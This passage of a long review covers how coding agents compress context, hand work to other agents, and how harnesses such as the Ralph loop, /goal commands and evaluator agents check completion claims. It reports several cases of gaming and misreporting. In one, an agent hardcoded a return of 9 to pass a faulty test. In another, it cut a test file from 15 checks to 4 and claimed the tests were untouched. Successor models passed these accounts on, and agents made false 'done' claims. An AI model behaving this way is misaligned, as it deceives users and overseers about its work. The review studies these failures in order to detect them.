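The gains range from 2.1 percentage points (two of 95 tasks) to 8.9 points (15 of 168). The average success rate rose by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three of the four settings and fell by one point in the fourth. The judge cost less than $0.002 per task.

The results depended on which model judged the entries. In three of the four settings, when the model that wrote the summary also judged its entries, the agent solved fewer tasks in all three runs than it did with no deletions. When asked repeatedly, that model also changed its answer for 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

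### When the deleted to-do was true

Source-Judged Compaction kept only 28.5% to 64.9% of open to-dos, depending on the benchmark and model. Since entries without a source were correct about as often as the rest, most of the deleted to-dos were probably true. Deleting them did little harm in the tests because each task was a single instruction that remained in the context. In one exception, the judge deleted a note that limited a text message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed two of its three runs.

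A long coding project depends more on such notes. In the hotel project, if the agent has read the specification file, the seven missing features can be traced to that tool output. A reminder to run the e-mail tests cannot be traced to any output, because the tests never ran. The judge could delete the reminder but keep an entry stating that the e-mail template is on disk, leaving the agent with a record of the work on the e-mails but no sign that they were untested.

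A false "done" might also pass the filter. An entry such as "Confirmation e-mails done, template in `emails/confirm.html`" contains a file path from a tool output, which could be enough for the judge to keep it. Min and Chen acknowledge that the filter keeps entries that draw a wrong conclusion from a real observation.

*SpecCompact* (2026), a method for speeding up compaction, uses a stricter check. Its summary lists done, in-progress and blocked work under separate headings, and a verifier must reject any line "promoted beyond what the trajectory confirms". This check fits the e-mail error better because it tests whether the history justifies the word "done", not just whether part of the entry has a source.

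A harness that deletes unsupported entries could protect the list of remaining work by keeping it in a file. Once the agent reads the file, the list is a tool output, so it has a source. This would protect Anthropic's feature list, including any false pass marks in it.

It is unclear how much such repairs matter for strong models working on files. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found no compaction strategy that consistently beat the model's default summary on long tasks. One reason is that an agent can recover its goal and progress by re-reading its files. *You don't need long context* reports that performance on software engineering tasks didn't collapse even when the model took at most one action before each compaction. Neither result concerns the accuracy of the agent's closing report.

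### Checking the summary against the agent's next steps

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares a summary with what the agent does next, instead of looking for the summary's sources. In most harnesses, the agent waits while the compressor works. Slipstream lets the agent continue from its full history, so its next steps can't reflect any error in the new summary. In the coding tests, the agent took an average of 3.7 steps before the summary was ready.

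A judge then gives the summary two scores from 0 to 10. One measures whether the agent's steps follow the summary's open items, and the other measures whether the summary contains the facts those steps rely on. If the scores average at least 7, the agent continues from the summary and the extra steps. Otherwise, Slipstream corrects the summary using the judge's diagnosis and the recent steps, so it can restore missing information, which Source-Judged Compaction cannot do.

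In one coding example, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but keep them in another. It had finished the first file when the compressor wrote a summary with an instruction to remove the function "from everywhere". The agent followed that instruction and broke the code. An agent with the full history would have left the second file alone and started testing, which would have conflicted with the summary.

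Slipstream raised the success rate on the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. The table gives the results for two open models at three compaction thresholds.

| Model | Threshold in tokens | Ordinary compaction | Slipstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4,000 | 23.4% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6,000 | 22.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8,000 | 20.4% | 29.2% |
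| Seed-OSS-36B | 4,000 | 29.6% | 35.8% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6,000 | 30.6% | 37.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 8,000 | 38.0% | 40.6% |

On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, the gain was 1.3 to 4.6 points. Chen, Pan and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B on the coding tasks with the extra steps but no judge. Its accuracy stayed close to what it was with ordinary compaction, so the improvement came from checking and correcting the summaries.

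The judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of the coding summaries, which seems low for such a gain. But the middle threshold was about a fifth of the average run's length, so compaction happened several times per run. With five compactions and a 7% rejection rate, about 30% of runs would have at least one corrected summary.

Slipstream could catch some false completion entries. Its judge is instructed to give the lowest plan score when a summary lists nothing open but the agent keeps working. That limits the average score to 5 at most, so Slipstream rejects the summary. This rule should catch a summary that lists the whole hotel site as finished while the agent goes on to build cancellations. But if the summary listed only the untested e-mails as finished, the agent's steps on cancellations might not reveal the error.

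The coding test wasn't designed to measure completion claims. Its instructions told the agent to spend its steps "on edits, not verification" and called further tests after a plausible fix a waste. An agent could follow these instructions, submit a wrong fix and report success even if its summary was accurate.

### Training the agent to behave as if it had the full history

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, use a similar comparison to train the model. A harness normally can't tell which summary caused a failure many steps later, so a reward for solving the task gives the model little guidance on how to summarise. RECAP adds a measure of how much each compaction changes the model's behaviour:

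D = Σ KL( π(· | h̃, s) ‖ π(· | h, s) )

Here h is the context before compaction, h̃ is the compacted context, and s is everything added since compaction. The function π gives the model's probabilities for its next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are the same. The sum runs over the tokens of the agent's actions until the next compaction or the end of the task.

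Training uses D in two ways. It rewards the model for summaries that lead to a low D, and it adjusts the actions after compaction towards those the model would favour with its earlier context intact. The overall objective adds these to the usual reward for solving the task:

J = J_task − λ E[D]

The weight λ sets how much the change in behaviour counts. The method needs no extra runs because it can compute both sets of probabilities from the same run.

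Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a 32,000-token window. With RECAP, the model solved 51.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 46.8% when only task success earned a reward. A version trained and tested with a 128,000-token window and no compaction solved 55.5%, so RECAP closed about half the gap. On BrowseComp-Plus, a web search benchmark, RECAP raised accuracy from 58.2% to 62.8%.

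Both parts of the method contributed to the coding result. Rewarding better summaries alone gave 47.9%, and training the later actions alone gave 47.1%. This suggests the agent must also learn to work from a summary.

The coding gain depended heavily on λ. Jiang and colleagues tried four values and chose the best on separate validation tasks. On the test tasks, the other three gave 46.3%, 46.5% and 49.8%, so two of them were no better than the 46.8% baseline. The experiments covered only one small model, with at most three compactions per run.

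RECAP's measure treats the agent's behaviour with its earlier context as correct. If the agent with that context would report the hotel's e-mails as finished without testing them, a summary that leads to the same report gets a low D. The task reward counteracts this only when the e-mails turn out to be broken. If they happen to work, the agent would still earn the full reward, and so would be rewarded for reporting untested work as finished.

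## Taking over an interrupted task

An agent that takes over another agent's unfinished work has the original request, the code and whatever record comes with them. It never had the earlier history in its own context. Two studies from 2026 varied the record passed on while keeping the code the same.

### Interrupting an agent at three points

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) used 75 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all rated at 15 minutes to four hours of work. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, started each task. The harness saved the repository at up to three points: after the first source code edit, after the first test or build result following an edit, and after the first edit following a failed check. All 75 runs reached the first two points and 31 reached the third, which gave 181 handoff points.

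At each point, a successor agent received the saved repository, the original task and one of four views of the earlier run.

| View | What the successor learned about the earlier run | Median length of first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Repository only | nothing beyond the files | 7,200 characters |
| Raw trace | the full log of commands, edits and outputs | 87,000 characters |
| Summary notes | a free-form account that a model wrote from the log | 9,800 characters |
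| Structured notes | fixed fields, some filled by the harness and some by a model | 10,000 characters |

The successors were three open models, Qwen3.6-27B itself, Gemma-4-31B and Devstral-Small-2-24B. Each continued from every point with every view, for 2,172 runs in total. The prompt included a warning that the existing work might be wrong and that handoff details were "historical notes from the previous agent, not ground truth". The results therefore come from successors that had explicit instructions to check what they inherited.

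### Less rework, slightly more success

KC and Budathoki use "handoff debt" to mean the extra effort a successor spends because the record is inadequate. They measured effort in agent events (the model's actions and the tool outputs) and in prompt tokens, but did not count repeated commands directly. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median effort.

| Successor | Measure | Repository only | Raw trace | Summary notes | Structured notes |
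|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| | events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| | prompt tokens | 1.63M | 0.81M | 0.60M | 0.66M |
| Gemma | solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| | events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| | prompt tokens | 0.74M | 0.30M | 0.32M | 0.32M |
| Devstral | solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |
| | events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| | prompt tokens | 3.94M | 1.66M | 2.30M | 2.30M |

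Any record of the earlier run considerably reduced the successors' effort, though the figures for notes exclude the effort of writing them. Success improved less. The raw trace raised it for all three successors, but the gains from notes were statistically clear only for Devstral.

The averages combine very different situations. The first agent had already fixed the bug at 61 of the 181 points, although it was still working. At 110 points the task was unfinished, and at 10 the agent had broken something that used to work. Pooling the three successors gives these success rates:

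| State at the interruption | Runs per view | Repository only | Raw trace | Summary notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already solved | 183 | 87% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Unfinished | 330 | 18% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Existing behaviour broken | 30 | 13% | 53% | 33% | 23% |

Successors with only the repository spoiled 13% of the work that was already correct, while those with either kind of notes spoiled about 4%. Each kind of notes led to 29 more solved runs than the repository alone, more than half of them because the successor didn't spoil correct work. Notes helped only a little on unfinished tasks. An accurate record of finished work is therefore useful, and a successor that distrusted every "done" would lose that benefit.

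### The structured note, field by field

The harness fills seven fields of the structured note from its logs and the saved repository. A model writes the other seven after reading the log. In the main study, this was Qwen, the model that had done the work. The entries below are hypothetical and describe a version of the hotel project in which the agent runs the payment tests, edits the code for confirmation e-mails and is then interrupted.

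| Filled by the harness | Entry |
|---|---|
| Repository change state | source code changed |
| Changed source files | `emails/confirm.py` |
| Non-source artifacts, such as scratch files | none observed |
| Validation outcome after the latest source change | none observed |
| Latest validation command | `pytest tests/test_payment.py` |
| Latest validation evidence | 6 passed |
| Continuation state | unresolved; needs completion |

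| Written by the model | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problem understanding | guests need an e-mail after booking |
| Work completed | confirmation e-mails done, all tests pass |
| Evidence observed | test run passed |
| Observed failures or error evidence | none |
| Remaining uncertainty | none |
| Rollback notes | nothing to undo |
| Recommended next action | start on cancellations |

The two halves of the note conflict about the e-mails. The model's entry is based on a real test run, but that run covered payments and came before the last edit. The harness's fields show both facts, so a successor that compares the halves has a reason to test the e-mails before starting on cancellations. If the model had written the whole note, nothing in it would contradict "all tests pass".

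The continuation state is less reliable as an observation than the other harness fields. KC and Budathoki define its values by whether the repository is "resolved", which elsewhere in the paper means passing the official tests, but they don't explain how the harness fills this field. If it uses the official tests, the successors had information that no harness would have on a real project. There, a harness would have to write "unresolved" until it had recorded a relevant test passing after the last edit.

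The study also doesn't test whether separating the two halves helps. No successor received only the harness's fields or only the model's, and structured notes and free-form summaries each led to 252 solved runs out of 543. The argument for the separation is that it gives the successor evidence against false claims, but the study planted none.

### Checking self-reports against observations

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a practitioner's case in which this evidence was missing. An agent resumed a task whose list was marked nearly complete, although the earlier attempt had changed no files. The resumed agent ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete, also without changing any files. A harness-written entry "changed source files: none" would have contradicted the list. This is a single second-hand anecdote, but it is an unusually clear example of a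 false record leading to a false completion claim.

If a harness instead relies on the model to mark its own claims as unverified, later summaries may drop the mark. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested this with claims that someone had authorised an action, such as a password reset. Five methods of compressing agent memory lost the unverified status in 36% to 90% of their notes, while ordinary summarisers lost it in 10% to 13% of outputs.

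Observed fields can also mislead, because they record what ran but not whether it was the right thing to run. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent changed a form and its server code, ran a successful build and reported "All changes are in place." But the form did not cover the workflow the user needed. A structured note listing the changed files and the successful build would have made the false claim look better supported.

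A stricter harness can test the claim itself. In *Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a small model explored a repository and wrote a handoff for a stronger model that would fix the bug. The small model claimed to have reproduced the bug in 249 of 266 handoffs. The harness reran each claimed command on the unrepaired code, where a command that reproduces the bug should fail. It found that 50 claims were genuine and 174 were demonstrably false, and it removed the false ones before the handoff. These claims concerned a first step rather than a finished task, and the error rate comes from one 7-billion-parameter model. The study did not test successors that received the false claims, so the harm they would have done is unknown.

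### Passing a run between weaker and stronger models

A user may also hand off a task because they want a different model. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied switches in both directions, for example to a stronger model when a cheap one struggles, or to a cheaper model when the hard part seems finished. The study used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol.

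The switch happened at one of seven points, from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the first model's usual run length on tasks of similar difficulty. The second model always received the edited files, along with either the full trajectory (every message, tool call and output), a summary by one of the two models, or just a message that a previous agent had worked on the task. The comparison includes only tasks that the first model was still working on at the switch.

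The table gives success rates and average cost per task, including the first model's share.

| What the second model received | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Summary by the second model | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
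| No trajectory or summary | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| *Weaker model alone* | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| *Stronger model alone* | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |

When the stronger model took over, giving it a summary written by the first model instead of the full trajectory cut the cost by 53% for Claude and 25% for GPT. Most of the saving came from cheaper steps after the switch, since the number of steps hardly changed. Success rose by 2.6 points for Claude and 1.3 points for GPT, though the GPT gain could be due to chance. When the cheaper model took over, a summary did not reduce the cost and made no clear difference to success.

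When a stronger model took over from a weaker one, it solved more tasks with no account of the earlier work than with the full trajectory, by 3.1 points for Claude and 12.2 for GPT. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, leaving out the account lowered the solve rate by 4.7 and 5.6 points, respectively. For Claude, discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus would do even better, solving 79.2% of the tasks for $0.90 each, including the money already spent on Haiku.

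The two studies' results on full logs seem to conflict, because the logs helped every successor in *Handoff Debt* but held back the stronger models in Ganz and colleagues' study. The successor's ability relative to the first agent may explain part of this, since KC and Budathoki's successors were all fairly small models, similar in size to the first agent. KC and Budathoki also labelled the log as another agent's history and warned the successor to verify it, whereas Ganz and colleagues passed it on as the ongoing conversation, without announcing the change of model. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised its success by only about one point, so disclosure alone doesn't explain the difference.

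### Neither study measured early stops

Neither study reports how often a successor stopped too early, falsely claimed completion, or trusted an overstated note. KC and Budathoki read individual runs and found successors that relied too heavily on the first agent's interpretation, but they don't say how many.

The paper's measure of effort could conceal the problem, because a successor that accepts a false "done" and stops at once produces very few events and so looks efficient. With structured notes, 260 of the 330 takeovers of unfinished tasks still ended without a working fix. Some may have run out of time or steps and others may have ended with a confident closing message, but the paper doesn't report how many fell into each group. Early stopping is unlikely to explain most of the saved effort, since overall success didn't fall.

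The step counts in *The Handoff Tax* hint that a model can put too much trust in the work it inherits. Excluding the steps taken by Luna, the weaker model, Sol worked for about 7 steps after receiving Luna's trajectory, 8 or 9 after receiving a summary and 15 after receiving neither. It solved the most tasks when it received neither. Sol may have accepted Luna's account and finished too soon, or it may have built on a wrong diagnosis. Opus took about 27 steps both with Haiku's full trajectory and with no account, so the pattern doesn't hold for both pairs.

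*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) scored the successor's account of progress. In 148 of its tasks, the successor had to keep a progress report up to date as messages described file changes, test results and failed attempts. With a structured record of the earlier work, the six models met between 67% and 89% of the scoring criteria on average. But the successors never opened a file or ran a test, and the researchers planted no false completion entries.

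### Inheriting a false record

A direct test would change one unfinished item in an accurate handoff note to "done" and compare how successors ended their work. The closest experiment is in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026). In 30 of its 240 tasks, the model under test took over a whole session in which a weaker model had cheated on a test, endorsed misconduct or written something untrue. Most of the false messages came word for word from real sessions. To pass, the successor had to check and repair the work, tell the team and make no false claims of its own.

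Five leading models passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they did the same tasks from the start. The rates ranged from 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for Gemini 4 Argon. Coding was harder, with 56 failures in 165 takeovers. In 44 of those failures, the cheat was still in the final code.

In one case, a faulty test expected the answer 9 where the correct answer was 0. The earlier model, Kimi K3, had added a line that returned 9 for exactly that input and reported that the tests passed. Opus 5.5 recognised that 9 was wrong but kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and reported the failure. In a similar case, the earlier model had changed the test itself. Astra kept the change and reported success, while Opus restored the original test.

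A pilot case outside the scored set comes closer to a planted false "done". DeepSeek V4 Pro accurately reported a failing check. It had also cut the test file from 15 checks to 4, and it then told the team that the tests were untouched. Astra, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each took over this session, and all three dismissed the accurate report as a mistake and submitted the shortened file as unmodified. The original file was no longer in the workspace and the remaining tests passed, so a harness that recorded only the last test result would have supported the false account.

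In a small follow-up, Wu and colleagues showed successors the diff, a line-by-line list of the earlier model's changes. An edited test file survived in 1 of 18 runs with the diff, compared with 17 without it. This is the most direct evidence that showing a successor what actually changed can correct a false account it inherited. The diff helped much less with special-case code like Kimi's, which survived in 16 of 24 runs with the diff and 22 without it. Opus had already noticed that line without a diff and judged it harmless, so more information might not have changed its decision.

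These results don't isolate the effect of a false record. In the coding cases that Wu and colleagues describe, a scripted colleague often also pressed for the shortcut. The takeovers differ from the fresh starts in both the code and the messages. The 165 coding takeovers also come from only about a dozen tasks.

Successors can also correct a false claim in conversation but leave it in the record. In a simulated clinical trial, DeepSeek V4 Pro inherited a note that no discrepancies had been found between the forms and the patients' charts. It found two unrecorded falls and told the lead researcher about them. It opened the note three times without editing it, so anyone relying on the file alone would still have read that no discrepancies had been found.

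*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested agents on simulated decisions outside coding, giving them outdated memories rather than false completion claims. The agents could check only a limited number of items. When they chose which ones, 38 of 150 decisions matched the current facts, compared with 147 of 150 when the researchers reassigned one of those checks to the item that mattered most. The agents could usually have discovered that the memory was wrong, but they checked other items.

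## Harnesses that take the decision to stop away from the agent

In the basic agent loop, a false report of success ends the run. A harness can instead treat the report as a request to stop and grant it only under certain conditions. The Ralph loop sends the agent back to work until it writes a specified phrase. The goal command in Claude Code has a second model read the conversation and decide whether the work meets a stated condition. Anthropic's three-agent harness goes furthest by having a second model open the app in a browser and test it.

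### The Ralph loop

The Ralph Wiggum technique, named after a character in *The Simpsons*, is a loop that gives an agent the same prompt over and over until the agent has finished the work. The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley described it around the middle of 2025, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on software development.

Anthropic offers a version for Claude Code as a plugin called *Ralph Loop*. According to the plugin's page, the user supplies a prompt, a maximum number of iterations and a completion phrase such as "DONE". When Claude tries to end the session, a stop hook (code that the harness runs at that moment) blocks the exit and submits the prompt again. The changed files and git history stay in place, so Claude can build on its earlier work. The loop ends when Claude writes the phrase, the iterations run out or the user cancels.

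The hook only looks for an exact match with the phrase, according to Panaversity, which publishes a course on coding agents and advises users to rely on the iteration limit for safety. It doesn't examine the work. Suppose the hotel agent has built five of twelve features. The hook sends it back if it ends with "The booking site is complete", because the phrase is missing, but lets it stop if it ends with "DONE".

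Some of these harnesses add checks. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* (2026) describes a script that picks the next unfinished task from a list, calls the agent with a fresh context, runs tests and records the result. This resembles Anthropic's feature-list harness, except that the script runs the tests. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reminds the agent of any open items on a to-do list before accepting its claim to be finished. This catches forgotten items but not items wrongly marked as done.

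*BenchmarkAnything* (2026) presents a system that turns software projects into benchmarks for processor simulators. Whatever the agent claims, the system's loop ends only when the program includes all the libraries it needs, runs without crashing and completes the section to be measured.

### A cosmology solver with a 0.1% target

In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) recommends the plain version for long tasks. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. He aimed to match CLASS, an established solver, to within 0.1%, which is about how closely CLASS agrees with CAMB, the other standard program.

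Mishra-Sharma warns of "agentic laziness", in which a model finds an excuse to stop partway through a long task, such as that it is late and the work can continue tomorrow. His sample command for the Ralph loop tells Claude to keep working until it reaches 0.1% accuracy "across the entire parameter range". It allows up to 20 iterations and sets "DONE" as the completion phrase.

Over a few days, Claude reached sub-percent agreement with CLASS across the solver's outputs. The target was 0.1%, so an error of 0.5% would count as sub-percent but still be five times too large. In some regimes, the solver also did not match CLASS acceptably. If Claude wrote "DONE" in response to the sample command, that was a premature completion claim.

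The post doesn't report whether it did, how many iterations it used or how it would have done without the loop. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), an earlier version of the post, adds that the agent didn't run continuously and needed several restarts. The restarts may have contributed to the progress as much as the loop did.

The solver's tests also had a serious gap because, for a while, Claude ran them at only one parameter point, meaning one set of values for quantities such as the share of dark energy in the universe. Two programs can agree at that point and differ elsewhere. An agent that reran those tests to check whether it was finished would see them all pass, however many times the harness prompted it to check.

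### Why asking again helps, and when it doesn't

An early stop does much less harm in the loop, because the agent loses one iteration instead of the rest of the run. The loop also shows the agent the completion criterion again right after it tries to stop. Mishra-Sharma reports that the agent then admits that the work falls short and continues. This is plausible, because Yang and colleagues found that the evidence against most false claims already existed when the agent made them, so an agent that stopped too soon may only need a reason to look at that evidence.

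However, the question gives the agent no new evidence. An agent that misread the specification will probably misread it again, and one whose summary lists the hotel's e-mails as tested has no obvious reason to test them. Models that reviewed finished code in BOBA did little better than guessing, so a second look at the code may not be enough either.

Repetition also gives the agent more chances to make the same mistake, because a single false "DONE" ends the loop. Suppose the work needs n iterations, and at the end of each unfinished one the agent writes the phrase with probability q. The chance that the loop lasts until the work is finished is:

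P(loop lasts) = (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

With n = 10 and q = 10%, the chance is only 39%. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, which they often won't be. If an agent stops out of habit, q may be close to zero once it rereads the prompt, but q is close to one if the agent wrongly believes that it has finished. The loop is therefore a better remedy for habitual early stops than for mistaken beliefs about the state of the work.

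An agent that can't meet the criterion has no honest way to end the loop before the iterations run out. If it can't reach 0.1% accuracy for some parameter values, it can only exit early by writing a false "DONE".

### The goal command in Claude Code

Anthropic added the `/goal` command to Claude Code on 12 May 2026, according to the website Mythos. The user types the command followed by a condition, such as "all tests in a certain folder pass". Anthropic's official documentation, *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, describes how the command works.

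Each time Claude finishes a turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which is Haiku by default on Anthropic's own service. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- "Not yet met" starts another turn, in which Claude uses the reason as guidance.
- "Met" ends the goal and records it as achieved.
- "Impossible" ends the goal and records it as failed.

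The last verdict provides the exit that the Ralph loop lacks. The harness also stops the loop if Claude answers the evaluator several times in a row without using a tool. If a background command or subagent is still running when a turn ends, the harness postpones the evaluation so that, for example, a long test run can finish first.

The evaluator can't call tools, run commands or read files, so it can judge only from the evidence Claude has brought into the conversation. Anthropic advises users to write conditions that Claude's output can show have been met. A good condition has a measurable end state, a stated way to prove it and any constraints on what Claude may change.

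In the hotel project, "the booking site is complete" would be a poor condition, because the evaluator might have little evidence besides Claude's claim. A better condition would require Claude to list the twelve features from the specification, name a test for each and run the whole test suite at the end. The evaluator could then detect a missing feature or a failed test that Claude's report left out. It still couldn't detect that the cancellation test only checks whether the page loads, unless the test's code appeared in the conversation.

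Constraints, such as a ban on changing existing tests, are harder to check. The evaluator might look for edits in the conversation, but a shell command can change a file without displaying the change. The condition could require Claude to print a diff of the test files against the starting version. Diffs helped successor agents catch edited tests in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. They might also help an evaluator, though nobody has tested this for the goal command.

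Compaction could weaken the check too. The documentation doesn't specify whether the evaluator receives the original history or the shortened one after a compaction. If it receives the shortened one, a summary that lists untested e-mails as finished could lead the evaluator to make the same error as Claude. A condition that requires a complete test run at the end would reduce this risk, because the new output would come after the summary.

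Users can add a limit such as "or stop after 20 turns", but the evaluator judges this from the conversation as well. The Ralph plugin's iteration limit doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

Anthropic gives no figures for how often the evaluator accepts unfinished work. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra missed some unfaithful reports even though it could search the stored record. Haiku, the default evaluator, is a much weaker model and may well miss more. Users who want a firmer check can write a stop hook that runs a script.

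### Codex leaves the verdict to the working model

OpenAI released its own `/goal` command for Codex on 30 April 2026, twelve days before Anthropic, and made it generally available on 21 May (Vaughan, 2026, *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*). The two commands look alike, but in Codex the agent that does the work also decides when it has reached the goal. The *Prompting* page of OpenAI's Codex documentation confirms that Codex uses the goal text to judge whether the task is complete.

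According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the harness stores the goal with the conversation. When a turn ends, the harness starts another if the goal is still active, budget remains, and the user has not sent anything new. The prompt for the new turn repeats the goal and tells the agent to compare it with concrete evidence, such as changed files and test output, before marking it complete.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
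|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the goal is met | a separate small model | the working model |
| Evidence available for the decision | the condition and the conversation | the conversation, files and commands |
| Can run a test before deciding | no | yes |
| If the goal can't be met | the evaluator can return "impossible" | the agent should stop and report the obstacle |
| Limit on the run | an optional clause that the evaluator judges | a budget that the harness tracks |

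OpenAI's guide does not treat running out of budget as completion. When the budget runs out, the agent should stop, summarise its progress and name the next useful step. Only the user or the harness can pause or clear a goal, but the model can mark it complete. The guide requires evidence of completion but describes no separate check that would reject an unsupported claim.

Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the model doing the work is the worst judge of whether it has finished. That favours Anthropic's use of a separate evaluator in Claude Code, but the evaluator can only detect that a test is missing, while the working model in Codex can run the test before it decides. A separate evaluator should therefore be better at catching claims that contradict the conversation, and the working model is better placed to fill gaps in the evidence if it looks for them.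 Neither company's documentation compares the two approaches on the same tasks.

Codex's audit also depends on the continuation prompt reaching the model. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI /goal*, cites a bug report that long-running goals could lose this prompt after a compaction. The agent could then lose the instruction to check its work along with its detailed history. As of May 2026, Vaughan suggested working around the bug by splitting large goals into smaller ones with tighter budgets.

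The wording of a goal can make it easier for an agent to finish honestly. In an example from OpenAI, Codex had to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper about neural networks that learn trading strategies. The goal was to end with a report that separated reproduced results from approximate and blocked ones. Codex rebuilt much of the work but couldn't repeat the original training exactly, because the paper lacked the random seeds and saved models. It could still meet the goal by reporting a partial reproduction. OpenAI chose this single demonstration, so it shows how such a goal works but not how often Codex reports its results accurately.

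### A contract before each sprint

Both goal commands work from a condition that the user writes. In the three-agent harness described in Anthropic's March 2026 post on harness design, the user writes only one to four sentences, and the agents decide what counts as finished. Prithvi Rajasekaran, who wrote the post, built the harness because apps from earlier harnesses often looked impressive but had real bugs, and because agents tended to praise their own work.

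A planner first expands the user's request into a product specification. The planner leaves out detailed technical instructions because a mistake in them could spread to everything built from them. A generator then writes the code in sprints, one feature at a time, and an evaluator tests each sprint.

Before the generator writes any code for a sprint, it agrees on a contract with the evaluator. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify that it works. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and they exchange files until they agree. In one project, which built a game maker, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

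The contract, like Anthropic's earlier feature list, defines "done" before the code exists and replaces one broad judgement with many small ones. Unlike the list, it does not let the builder judge its own work. A feature that the planner left out of the specification would probably stay missing, as with the list.

When the generator hands over a sprint, the evaluator opens the running app through Playwright, a browser automation tool. It clicks through the interface as a user would and tests the server and the database state. It then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality.

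Each criterion has a minimum score, and the sprint fails if any score is below its minimum. For example, if every minimum were 6 out of 10, a sprint with scores of 9, 4, 9 and 8 would fail because of the 4, even though the average is 7.5. An attractive design therefore can't make up for a feature that doesn't work. After a failure, the generator receives a detailed account of what went wrong.

Two bugs in the game maker illustrate why the evaluator has to use the app. According to a condensed copy of Anthropic's post, the rectangle fill tool placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag. The function for filling the whole area existed, but nothing triggered it. Reordering animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" in the web address as a frame number. In both cases, an agent could find code for the feature in the repository and conclude that it was finished.

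### One game maker for $9 and another for $200

Rajasekaran gave a single agent and the full harness the same one-sentence request for a 2D game maker. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The times and costs below come from a copy of Anthropic's post.

| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Could the user play a game? | no | yes |

The single agent's app looked reasonable at first, but when Rajasekaran tried to play a game, the characters appeared on screen and didn't respond to input. The connection between the characters and the part of the program that runs the game was broken, and nothing in the interface showed where.

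The harness took 18 times as long and cost 22 times as much. Its planner turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, including sound effects and a way to share finished games. The result also had flaws. A character overlapped with a platform it had jumped onto, and one level had a wall too high to jump over, but the central feature worked.

Rajasekaran ran each setup only once, and the setups differed in far more than the evaluator. The harness also had a planner, a guide to visual design, separate sprints and a much larger budget. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times, or sent it back repeatedly with a Ralph loop. The single agent's app needed only one working connection to make its game playable, so a few more attempts might have fixed it. The post doesn't include that agent's closing message, so it isn't clear whether the agent claimed the game worked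 or merely stopped.

### When the evaluator is too lenient

The evaluator is also a language model, so it may accept flawed work as readily as the generator does. In early runs, Rajasekaran watched it find real problems, then rationalize them as minor and approve the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed subtle bugs.

He improved it by reading its logs, looking for decisions he disagreed with and changing its prompt to address them. He needed several rounds of this before he considered its grading reasonable. Even then, it missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features it hadn't tested thoroughly.

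Anthropic accepts that separating the roles doesn't remove the leniency by itself, but argues that developers can make a dedicated evaluator sceptical much more easily than they can make a generator critical of its own work. This may be because the generator has to stick with an approach long enough to build something, while the evaluator only has to find faults.

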